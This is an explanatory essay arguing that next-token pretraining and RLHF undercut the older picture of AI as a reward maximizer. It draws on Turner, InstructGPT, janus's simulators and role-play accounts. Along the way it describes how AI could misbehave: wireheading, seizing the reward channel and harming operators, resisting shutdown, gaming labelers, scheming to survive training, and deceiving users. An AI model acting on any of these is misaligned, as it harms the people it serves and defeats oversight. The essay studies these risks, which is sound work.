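# How language model training undercut the reward-maximizer picture of advanced AI

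## The reward-maximizer picture and the way language models are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving its actions a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring kinds of action more likely. Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumed that such AI would be trained this way and would therefore want reward for its own sake. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead train them mostly to predict text. They use reinforcement learning only afterwards, to adjust a model that can already write. Between 2020 and 2024, several authors argued that the older picture does not fit models trained this way.

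### The older argument

Laid out as a chain, it has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will come from reinforcement learning.
2. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize reward.
3. The trained system will therefore itself aim at reward.
4. A capable system with that aim will seize the channel through which reward reaches it, or the power to stop anyone from closing that channel.

The literature often combines these steps. The reinforcement learning theorists Everitt and Hutter (2016) called reinforcement learning the most promising framework then available for controlling generally intelligent agents. In the next sentence, they described the goal of a reinforcement learning agent as optimising a reward signal from an external evaluator. They gave no argument there that the trained system would adopt the aim of its training procedure.

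The field commonly described reinforcement learning as aiming to maximize reward. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and later rejected the reward-maximizer picture, quoted a well-known textbook near the top of his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave DeepMind's Atari player as an example, in a passage that appears in the forum essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*. He described it as learning to choose controller inputs that maximize the game score, which it receives as reward, and as playing many of the games very well.

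Reward maximization becomes worrying when a system, unlike an Atari player, is clever enough to work out that the score and the game are separate. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal itself in order to receive more reward, and Yampolskiy (2014) found many examples of it in human life. Drugs, for example, produce pleasant sensations directly, and counterfeiters make money, which is meant to measure the value of goods and services, without supplying either.

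In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that this "has an inherent tendency to produce the wireheading failure mode" as the system becomes more intelligent. He concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising. Turner (2024) quotes this argument in order to attack it in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The criticism of reinforcement learning spread widely. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) reported that people often called reinforcement learning inherently unsafe, with wireheading first on the list of reasons.

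Wireheading can be dangerous even though the machine only wants its reward counter to go up. People can repair the counter or unplug the machine, so a system that cares only about future reward has a reason to put itself beyond their reach. The limiting case is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximizes reward by definition. Even Turner accepts that AIXI would kill its operators and then wirehead forever, unless they had given it something like a constant reward. But he denies that real training produces anything resembling AIXI.

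### What "reward maximizer" can mean

The phrase "reward maximizer" covers three different claims. The weakest is that a system's behaviour earns a lot of reward in the situations it trained on. A stronger claim is that its behaviour is optimal, meaning no other behaviour would earn more. The strongest is that the system wants reward and chooses its actions to get it. The last premise of the older argument depends on the strongest claim, because only a system that wants reward has any motive to seize the reward channel. But the evidence that training works usually supports the weakest claim.

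*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which shows that an agent can score well throughout training while learning to pursue something other than reward. The agents were trained in a toy environment that gave reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so gathering keys was always worthwhile. In the test there were more keys than boxes. The trained agent had learned to pursue keys, and it went on competently collecting them even though most no longer opened anything.

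Some algorithms are proven to reach the best possible behaviour. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation, and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding situations to the ones that lead there until the estimates stop changing. Turner remarks that such an agent would eventually travel to the far side of the world to take drugs if doing so carried enough reward. But the proofs rest on conditions that the real world does not meet, such as the agent trying every available action at least once, which would soon lead it to destroy itself.

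With language models, the shortfall from optimality can even be measured. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an artificial reward, which was the score that a classifier of Amazon reviews gave for positive sentiment. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the highest score attainable at a given distance from the starting model. After two million practice continuations, their model still scored well below that maximum, and longer training closed most of the gap. How close a model comes to optimal doesn't show what it wants, since a lookup table of good moves could be optimal without wanting anything.

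There are two usable definitions of wanting. Turner's is behavioural: a reward optimizer not only gets lots of reward but also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, as a person might choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. Ngo and colleagues' definition concerns the system's internal workings. A policy, the trained rule that maps situations to actions, plans towards a goal if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured outcomes. Under this definition, the reward maximizer that the older argument requires is a system whose favoured outcome is reward.

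Turner disputes the inference that a system trained with reward will come to want reward. In the algorithms that practitioners use, he argues, reward is a training signal that governs how strongly each experience changes the network. He proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes that kind of action more likely in similar situations by strengthening the machinery behind it, which presumably deals with trash, cans and arm movements. Later the robot becomes able to work out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to go for the button, since nothing in its training has built up an interest in buttons. If it has come to care about putting trash away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing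 it would turn the robot into one that cares about something else.

The natural objection is that training selects for systems that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects equally hard for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for liking red objects. This defeats the claim that training *must* yield a reward maximizer. It does less to show that training is unlikely to yield one, because wanting reward is also a trait that accompanies getting it. Turner acknowledges that if thoughts about reward already help drive behaviour, training will strengthen them, and he considers this the most direct path to a system that cares about reward. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what a system is already computing when reward starts to arrive. His essay covers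 methods that adjust action probabilities directly from reward, including the algorithm OpenAI used for its assistants, but he wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

### How OpenAI trained an assistant in 2022

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used a recipe that Ziegler and colleagues had tried on GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had then improved the recipe for summaries of Reddit posts, using much larger models and checking the labelers' work more closely. The recipe has four stages, illustrated here with a request from OpenAI's instructions to its raters, "Write a story about a wise frog".

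The first stage, pretraining, produces the base model, here GPT-3. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous amount of internet text and penalises it at each position by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The model takes no actions at this stage, because the text already exists. But as Ziegler and colleagues noted when they set up the problem, the pretrained model does have a policy of a kind. If it is given the opening of a text and generates the rest one token at a time, its probabilities serve as a rule for acting, with tokens as the actions. Asked for a frog story, the base model might write one, or it might just as well continue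 with a list of further writing exercises, since web pages do that too.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same kind of training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors to write model answers to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because early users of GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. GPT-3 then learned to predict these answers as it had learned to predict web pages. A demonstration of a good frog story only makes frog stories more probable after requests for them. As in the first stage, nothing the model writes is scored.

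In the third stage, OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to score responses. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training pushes the number for the better response in each pair above the number for the worse one, so that the difference between them gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response. If one frog story scores one point above another, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a labeler would pick it. Only the differences between scores matter, so the developers shifted the scale to give the labelers' own demonstrations an average score of zero.

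The reward in this system is thus a moderately accurate prediction of contractors' opinions. Reward models of this kind predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. This accuracy should be judged against the labelers' agreement with one another, which was only about 73 percent. The labelers' instructions also affected the reward. When producing the training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations.

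Flaws in human judgment carry over into the score. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize, labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time. But the model was copying whole sentences, 71 percent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time from news articles. Copied sentences are seldom false, and the researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is quick to do. The model scored highly without summarizing in the intended sense, and this can be explained without supposing that it had any idea of the labelers or of a score.

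The fourth stage is reinforcement learning. The procedure draws one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the current model writes a response, and the reward model gives the whole response a single score. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares this score with a running estimate of the expected score. It then makes the response's tokens more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower, with a limit on how far one update can go. The episode then ends, and the next begins with another prompt. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such episodes, roughly eight for each prompt.

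The score has a deduction, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For language models it comes to this: take responses that the new model writes, ask of each how much more probable it is under the new model than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. In InstructGPT the starting model was the one fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a coefficient β of 0.02 set the price of moving away from it. That price is low. If training has made a certain frog story a hundred times more probable than it was, the deduction is about 0.09 points, which is the gap in score between two stories that labelers would choose between at 52 to 48. (The penalty also has an exact mathematical consequence, on which a good part of the case against the reward-maximizer picture rests.)

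Stiennon and colleagues gave two practical reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues published a sample from a model trained without the penalty, with a sentiment score as its only reward. The model continued a sentence about a woman's love for a man with a string of words ending in "easily easily easily!" The prose is terrible, but the product-review classifier that supplied the reward evidently scored it as very positive.

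An accident in the same project shows how mechanical the role of reward is. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever the labelers liked least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. The model went where the updates pushed it, which fits Turner's description of reward as a signal that shapes behaviour, although a run like this cannot show whether the finished model had any aims.

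Training on text prediction continued during reinforcement learning. The first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in further updates on GPT-3's original training text, with eight pretraining examples for every episode of reinforcement learning. They use the name InstructGPT for models trained with this mixture unless they say otherwise. The mixture worked well on the measure they cared about most, with labelers preferring the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time.

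Reward first changes the assistant's weights in the fourth stage, when the model can already use language and tends to answer requests. (The developers used reward-model scores to choose among the demonstration-only models they kept for comparison, but they chose the starting point for reinforcement learning by its prediction loss.) The model receives one reward per response, after the last token. The Atari player sees its score and keeps playing, but InstructGPT's episode ends when the reward arrives, and the reward never appears in the text the model works from. Within an episode, the model can affect the reward only through what it writes.

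Ngo and colleagues argued that the older worry could still apply to models trained this way. They agreed that most earlier writing on the risk was abstract and not grounded in modern machine learning, and they set out to restate the worry for models that are pretrained and then trained with human feedback. A model that has read the internet has read about neural networks, raters and reward. This knowledge could help it tell what its supervisors are looking for, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit of using it wherever that raised the score. Such a model might behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw in the scoring only where it predicted that nobody would notice. On Turner's own account, training can build on thoughts about reward that are present early, and pretraining is a possible source of them.

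The InstructGPT results cannot show which of these views is right. They record which answers labelers liked, so they are evidence that the behaviour scored well, but not of what goals the model has. The training method is partly consistent with the older argument. Its last stage is reinforcement learning with the stated objective of maximizing reward, less a penalty and with some text prediction mixed in. Which of the argument's four premises does this method contradict: that advanced AI will come from reinforcement learning, that such training aims to maximize reward, that the trained system adopts that aim, or that a capable system with that aim would try to control the reward channel?

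## What next-token prediction rewards and what it does not

Pretraining conflicts with the premise that advanced AI will come from reinforcement learning. The conflict could be only a difference in terminology, since anyone can negate a loss and call it a reward. Whether it is more than that depends on what behaviour the score favours and what a model could do to improve its score.

### Why the best prediction is a spread of probabilities

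Let c be the text so far and q(x | c) the probability that the model gives to x as the next token. If the document continues with x, the log loss is −log q(x | c), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model gave x a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%.

Now let p(x | c) be the true conditional distribution, meaning how often each token follows c in text of this kind. The model's average loss after c is

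L(q) = −Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This splits into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy, −Σ p log p. It measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The second part is a KL divergence, like the one in InstructGPT's penalty, but averaged over tokens from the text instead of tokens the model generates. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p and averaging over p gives Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 0, and the left-hand side is minus the divergence. So the loss is lowest exactly when q equals p for every token.

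Suppose the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The table compares log loss with a reward of one point per correct guess, for a model that guesses "yes" with the probability it assigns to "yes".

| Probability on "yes" | Average log loss (nats) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 66% |
| 99% | 1.39 | 69.6% |
| 100% | infinite | 70% |

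Log loss is lowest at the true frequencies. The reward for correct guesses keeps rising until the model always says "yes", because every guess moved from "no" to "yes" gains more than it loses. Reinforcement learning on that reward would drive "no" out altogether, whereas pretraining keeps it at 30%. (A developer can still get "yes" every time from the pretrained model by always taking its most probable token, but that is a choice about how to generate text.)

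The true distribution is an idealisation. A passage several hundred words long usually appears only once in the training text, so a model could in principle reach the lowest loss on that text by memorising what comes next. The derivation describes a real model only if the model predicts unseen text about as well as its training text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Its top guess was right 57.9% of the time on training passages and 58.0% on held-out ones. Its log loss was somewhat lower on the training passages, but the difference was within the margin of error.

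The same researchers also used a log score as an actual reward, in an online game built to measure how people spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, and said how likely one of them was to be the real continuation. They earned points according to a weighted logarithm of the probability they had put on the right answer. Shlegeris and colleagues show that a player who wants as many points as possible should state exactly what they believe. Log loss alone therefore doesn't distinguish a predictor from a reward maximizer, since someone who cares only about the score may still predict honestly. But honest prediction is such a player's best option only because they cannot change the text.

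### Predictions that never reach the text

A model in pretraining cannot change the text it is trained on. If it assigns 99% probability to "yes" and the next token is "no", it incurs a high loss, then predicts the following token with "no" in its context. Machine learning researchers use the term teacher forcing for this practice of having the model continue from the real text, whatever it predicted.

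Suppose the next word in a document is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A full stop always follows "yes", while any of a hundred equally likely words may follow "no". A good model's loss on the second token is then zero after "yes" and 4.61 nats after "no", or 1.38 on average. If the model gives the true probabilities for the first token, its average loss there is 0.61, for a total of 1.99. If it raises the probability of "yes" to 99%, its loss on the first token rises to 1.39, and its loss on the second stays at 1.38 because "no" still appears in the document just as often. If the developers instead wrote the model's own word into the document and continued scoring from there, the model could bring its loss to zero by choosing "yes" every time.

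*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show what causally influences what. The diagram includes the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it is supposed to maximize. The paper shows that an optimal agent can have a reason to control a feature of the world as a means to higher utility only if arrows lead from its decision to that feature and from there to its utility. A system that recommends posts meets this condition, because the posts affect users' opinions, which affect how often they click. In pretraining, the text and the prediction both affect the score, but no arrow leads from the prediction to the text.

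In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2023) calls training on next-token prediction "consequence-blind" and infers that it gives a model no incentive to make text easier to predict, to resist shutdown or to improve itself. An agent that *wanted* to predict well would have a reason to do all three.

The conclusion about easier text is the most secure, because for a fixed body of human writing it follows directly from the missing arrow. The conclusions about shutdown and self-improvement need a further step, because predictions in training can affect later scores. A prediction's loss changes the model's weights, and the developers may stop a run if the losses look bad. But gradient descent does not account for an update's effect on later batches of text. At each step it calculates only how a small change in the weights would alter the loss on the current batch.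 A habit of giving up accuracy now for the sake of the model's future would raise that loss, so the updates would tend to remove it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides experimental support for this step. The researchers had a simple model predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for both. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly zero on the next round. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current round and makes the next round easier. The model almost never learned to do this under ordinary gradient descent. It often did once the researchers added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The copying favored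 models that had lower error later because they had accepted higher error earlier, although the loss function was the same as before.

A second test in the same paper is less reassuring. The learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowered its present reward and raised its next one. The learning algorithm was set to count only the present reward, which should have made it defect. But Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate when it had also cooperated the round before, and its reward estimates credited the present move with the benefit of the earlier one. janus's inference therefore depends on the details of the training method as well as the objective. It is sound for plain gradient descent on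 a fixed corpus, which is roughly how GPT-3 learned.

The inference is weaker for later models, whose training text includes the output of earlier ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that the assumption then partly breaks down and that the effect on training is unclear. When a model's predictions influence the text it is predicting, they can also become self-fulfilling. The inference fails outright for InstructGPT's last training stage, where the model's first words become the context for the rest of its response, so training can reward the model for steering its own text towards whatever scores well.

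Even where the inference holds, it shows only that training does not encourage these behaviours. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not forbid it, and it may still occur for other reasons. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for accepting shutdown any more than for resisting it. Human writing also contains many characters who fight for their lives, and a good predictor has to assign high probability to their words.

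### Predicting people can demand more than human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against a view that some people find reassuring. On this view, a model trained to predict human writing only learns to imitate people, so it should end up about as capable as they are and think roughly as they do.

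His clearest example is a web page that lists large numbers, each the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a page by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring each product, which nobody knows how to do quickly for large numbers. If a prime has twenty digits, a model that can only guess each digit at random incurs a log loss of about 46 nats on it, while a model that could factor would incur almost none. Given the product, the true conditional distribution puts practically all its probability on the correct primes, even if the writer could not have computed them from the product.

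Most of Yudkowsky's other examples concern ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a model would have to know how the experiment came out to predict it. A writer may spend hours on a page that the model must predict in a single pass, one token at a time. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make may take a good deal of skill, even though making the mistake takes none. An actress who perfectly reproduces someone's errors need not be prone to them herself. So the mistakes a model makes when imitating people's writing are poor evidence of how much it could do.

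Yudkowsky wrote that the task was harder than being a human, and called this a "naked mathematical truth". A commenter on the essay objected that the comparison was a type error, because tasks can be compared only at a stated level of performance. Human brains also make predictions, about what the senses will report next, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. At the levels reached in 2023, GPT-4 and a person would each have failed at the other's task. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering the claim that models trained on human text have no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack, and for that it was enough that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. He is right about this narrower claim, and the prime numbers are enough to establish it.

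Experiments show that language models predict the next token better than people do. In another game that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't help much, and seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the odd way that models cut text into tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may win partly by storing more general knowledge than a person can. But their lead is no longer controversial. By 2026 it had become a nuisance to cognitive scientists who use language models to study how people read. Oh and Linzen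 complain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) that mainstream models have become less and less useful for this.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that a model could become a superhuman predictor of a fixed text, but the model still could not change that text. The argument does mean that we cannot assume such a model will be limited to human ability or will make its predictions by humanlike thought. However, it shows only which abilities the loss would reward, and a model may never acquire them. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not succeed in predicting the prime factors on a web page that lists products of primes followed by their factors when the primes are large.

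### What a low loss leaves open

janus argues that the model looks more than one token ahead, even though the loss measures one token at a time. To predict the next move in a record of a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply. The design of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT, also encourages looking ahead. When the network processes a token, it can look up the results of calculations it made at earlier tokens. Training therefore adjusts those earlier calculations to be useful later, even if that makes the prediction at the time somewhat less accurate. As evidence, janus cites research in which models retrieved facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appeared, even though the next word was almost certainly "is".

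In informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture, researchers trained transformers of four sizes so that the loss on later tokens could not influence how the model learned to process earlier ones. This hurt the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, only slightly, and hurt the larger ones, with up to 1.5 billion, more. The evidence is weak because the researchers published no figures, but it suggests that larger models gain more from preparing for later tokens.

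This kind of foresight is compatible with consequence-blindness, as Caspar Oesterheld showed with a toy model in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. One component of his model predicts a Fibonacci number, and a weaker component must then predict the next one. Asked for the tenth number, the first component could write 55.0000000000034, hiding the previous number, 34, in the decimals so that the weaker component need only add the two. Training would remove the hidden digits, because they make the first prediction wrong and the second component trains on the true 55 anyway. But if both components use a shared calculation, training will shape that calculation to serve both predictions. So the network can plan internally for later predictions, even though training doesn't reward it for changing its output to make them easier.

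The phrase "next-token predictor" thus describes a language model's training objective but little of its mechanism. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that people who use the phrase commonly confuse levels. It argues that a person is a predictor of sense data at the same level where a language model is a predictor of tokens, and that nobody takes this as a full account of how people think.

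Still, the objective is some guide to what a model can do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that understanding these systems requires attention to the problem they learned to solve, predicting the next word of internet text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* warns that a model can be good at this and still be bad at planning, and reports a failure that it attributes to next-token prediction rather than to the transformer. Teacher forcing may contribute, since the model is trained only on real text but must later continue from its own output.

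A model's goals are even harder to infer from its loss. Imagine two networks that give identical probabilities on every document, and so have the same loss. One has learned the patterns in text and has no aims. The other knows it is in training and predicts well because it wants to be deployed with its aims intact. The second network must use some of its capacity for scheming that doesn't improve its predictions. This is a reason to think it less likely, but doesn't prove that training would never produce it. janus thinks predictive training is relatively likely to yield a model that simply predicts, but also reports that many researchers expect the machinery needed to predict hard planning problems to care about the future.

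*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive exists if the best possible policies would gain from controlling something, while an intention lies in the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. The no-feedback argument concerns only incentives. Turner relied on a similar distinction when he argued that a system trained with reward need not want reward. His point also applies to prediction, so anyone who accepts it for reinforcement learning cannot assume that a system trained to predict must want only to predict, or must want nothing at all.

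*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposes testing pretrained language models directly, using the prisoner's dilemma from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and explains why the results would be hard to interpret. The test was made for learning algorithms, so the tester must first give a finished model the goal. If the tester does this in a prompt, the outcome may depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game with rewards for the present round only would be cleaner, and the essay would count cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model. But a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. The training text also contains many descriptions of people who make sacrifices for their own future, so a model that cooperates may only be continuing the game as such a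 person would play it.

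## Simulators, role play and personas

Several writers have based a general account of language models on the idea that a model may only be continuing a text as some person would. They argue that when a model's text shows somebody pursuing a goal, the goal belongs to a character in the text, and the network that produced the text need not share it. If they are right, the older argument's third premise, that a trained system takes on the aim of its training, fails to distinguish the network's aims from the character's, which might differ.

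The philosopher David Chalmers made an early version of the point soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He thought GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents, or an engine that could drive them, and suggested that perhaps those agents should be assessed for agency and consciousness.

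### The simulator and its simulacra

janus worked this idea out in a long essay in September 2022 and supplied the vocabulary that later writers use. A *simulator* is a model trained to predict its data, whatever its architecture and whether the data are text, pixels or the states of a game. To run it, one samples from its predictions, adds the sample to the input and lets it predict again. A *simulacrum* is anything that appears in the output and develops according to those predictions. It may be a character with plans, but a thunderstorm in a story is a simulacrum too.

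These terms rest on a comparison with physics. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student. Similarly, when GPT-3 fails a test under one prompt, we learn about the test-taker that the prompt produced, and another prompt may produce a better one. People had seen no need to separate the trained policy from the agent in a system like the Atari player, but janus thought GPT showed that this was an unexamined assumption. GPT can write a scene in which two characters have opposed aims, and either character may disappear when the scene changes.

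janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* says how loosely the network and its characters are connected. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective at all, with any degree of skill up to a ceiling set by the model's own power. The thesis follows from two premises. One is the orthogonality thesis long familiar in writing on AI risk, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. The other is that a model can in principle predict such agents.

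Reinforcement learning on a game score pushes the policy towards whatever wins points, so more training normally gives a better player. Training a model to predict text doesn't push it towards any one goal in that text. If a model is learning to predict the games of a beginner who keeps leaving her queen undefended, its loss falls as it imitates her blunders more accurately. Other parts of the training text record people with conflicting aims, and some, like the year in a timestamp, record no aim at all. janus concludes that a utility function is a poor description of both the text and the model that best predicts it.

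The thesis, as janus notes, covers only a model that aims its computation at prediction, so it does not rule out a network that picked up some other aim during training. "Any objective" also includes reward, so a character who wants as much reward as possible is, in principle, as easy to simulate as one who wants to find a lost dog. Whether a reward-seeking character appears depends on the prompt and on any later training.

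### Does somebody want to play the roles?

One could accept all of this and still say that the network is an agent with a single unusual desire, to play its parts well. The writer Gwern once remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it this way. janus found the description as odd as calling physics an agent that cares only about making the universe obey its laws. (Gwern's considered view turned out to be subtler, but janus thought the crude version common enough to need an answer.)

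An agent that valued good prediction would want easier text to predict and protection from shutdown, but pretraining gives a network no incentive to pursue either. janus also argued from parsimony. We observe a network that portrays characters. Saying that it does so because it enjoys or values the work assumes an agent behind the characters that is present under every prompt, and janus had seen no evidence of one. The network also doesn't favor any character. It will write a villain's clever plan and then the careless boast that ruins it, because stories often go that way.

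This is a good reason not to assume a hidden player, but a weaker reason to deny that one exists, because training can leave a network with traits that were never rewarded, and a network that predicted well in order to be deployed would write the same villain. janus allows for the possibility in a footnote. If a network did accidentally form preferences about the effects of its output during training, there would be little reason to expect them to concern text prediction.

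### How an author's beliefs get into a model

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model, though trained only on text, sometimes forms a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it, when predicting the next word. He also claims that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a writer's own state of mind would.

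He illustrates the claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its contributors believe one set of propositions, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who lists ten propositions that he or she believes, and no article carries a name. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them. A perfect predictor of this encyclopedia would have to average over the possible authors:

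p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | author).

The first factor is a guess about who is writing, and it sharpens as the article goes on.

The trained network behaved much like this formula. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% mixed the two sets as only a believer in both would. A simple linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy, which is about the best possible. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, even an ideal classifier would be right only 97.9% of the time at that point, because one in sixteen authors who believe everything will have drawn all five propositions from the same set. Andreas could also steer the network toward one type of author. When he started it in the average internal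 state for A articles, it wrote A articles 89% of the time.

According to Andreas, this network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. But within an article, a definite internal state makes it keep to one author's beliefs. He finds the same pattern in an experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints.

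Beliefs about a product are very different from plans, and Andreas does not claim that models infer authors reliably. In his first example, a GPT-3 model wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then contradicted itself by saying she had always made it for them as a child. But his evidence shows that talk of characters is more than a figure of speech, because a character's beliefs can correspond to something researchers can find in a network and change.

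### The game of twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing chatbots as role-players, but warn that this can wrongly suggest an actor who has learned a part in advance. They think an improvising actor is a closer match, and use the game of twenty questions to show why.

A user asks ChatGPT to think of an object without naming it, then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but the model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. Suppose the answers so far show that the object is green, alive and smaller than a hand. The user gives up and asks what it was, and the model answers that it was a frog. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, such as a caterpillar. Both replies start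 from the same transcript, and therefore the same internal calculations, and differ only in the random draw of tokens. If those calculations had settled on a frog at the beginning, the model would have answered "frog" each time.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open during a conversation instead of settling on one at the start. The range consists of the characters who could have said everything so far, some more probable than others, and each new line narrows it. They call this a superposition of simulacra. On their account, the chatbot is role-playing "all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. Users who "jailbreak" it into making threats have therefore only moved it to another part of the range, though some believe they have exposed its real nature.

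Regenerating answers also gives a rough way to tell kinds of falsehood apart. A model making something up will give widely different answers on different tries. One portraying an honest person with outdated information will give much the same wrong answer each time. A model playing a liar may be consistent too, but it will tell different people different things. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that sells used cars. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A chatbot playing a dishonest dealer would lie to each about whichever fact that buyer doesn't know, so an investigator posing as both buyers could catch it.

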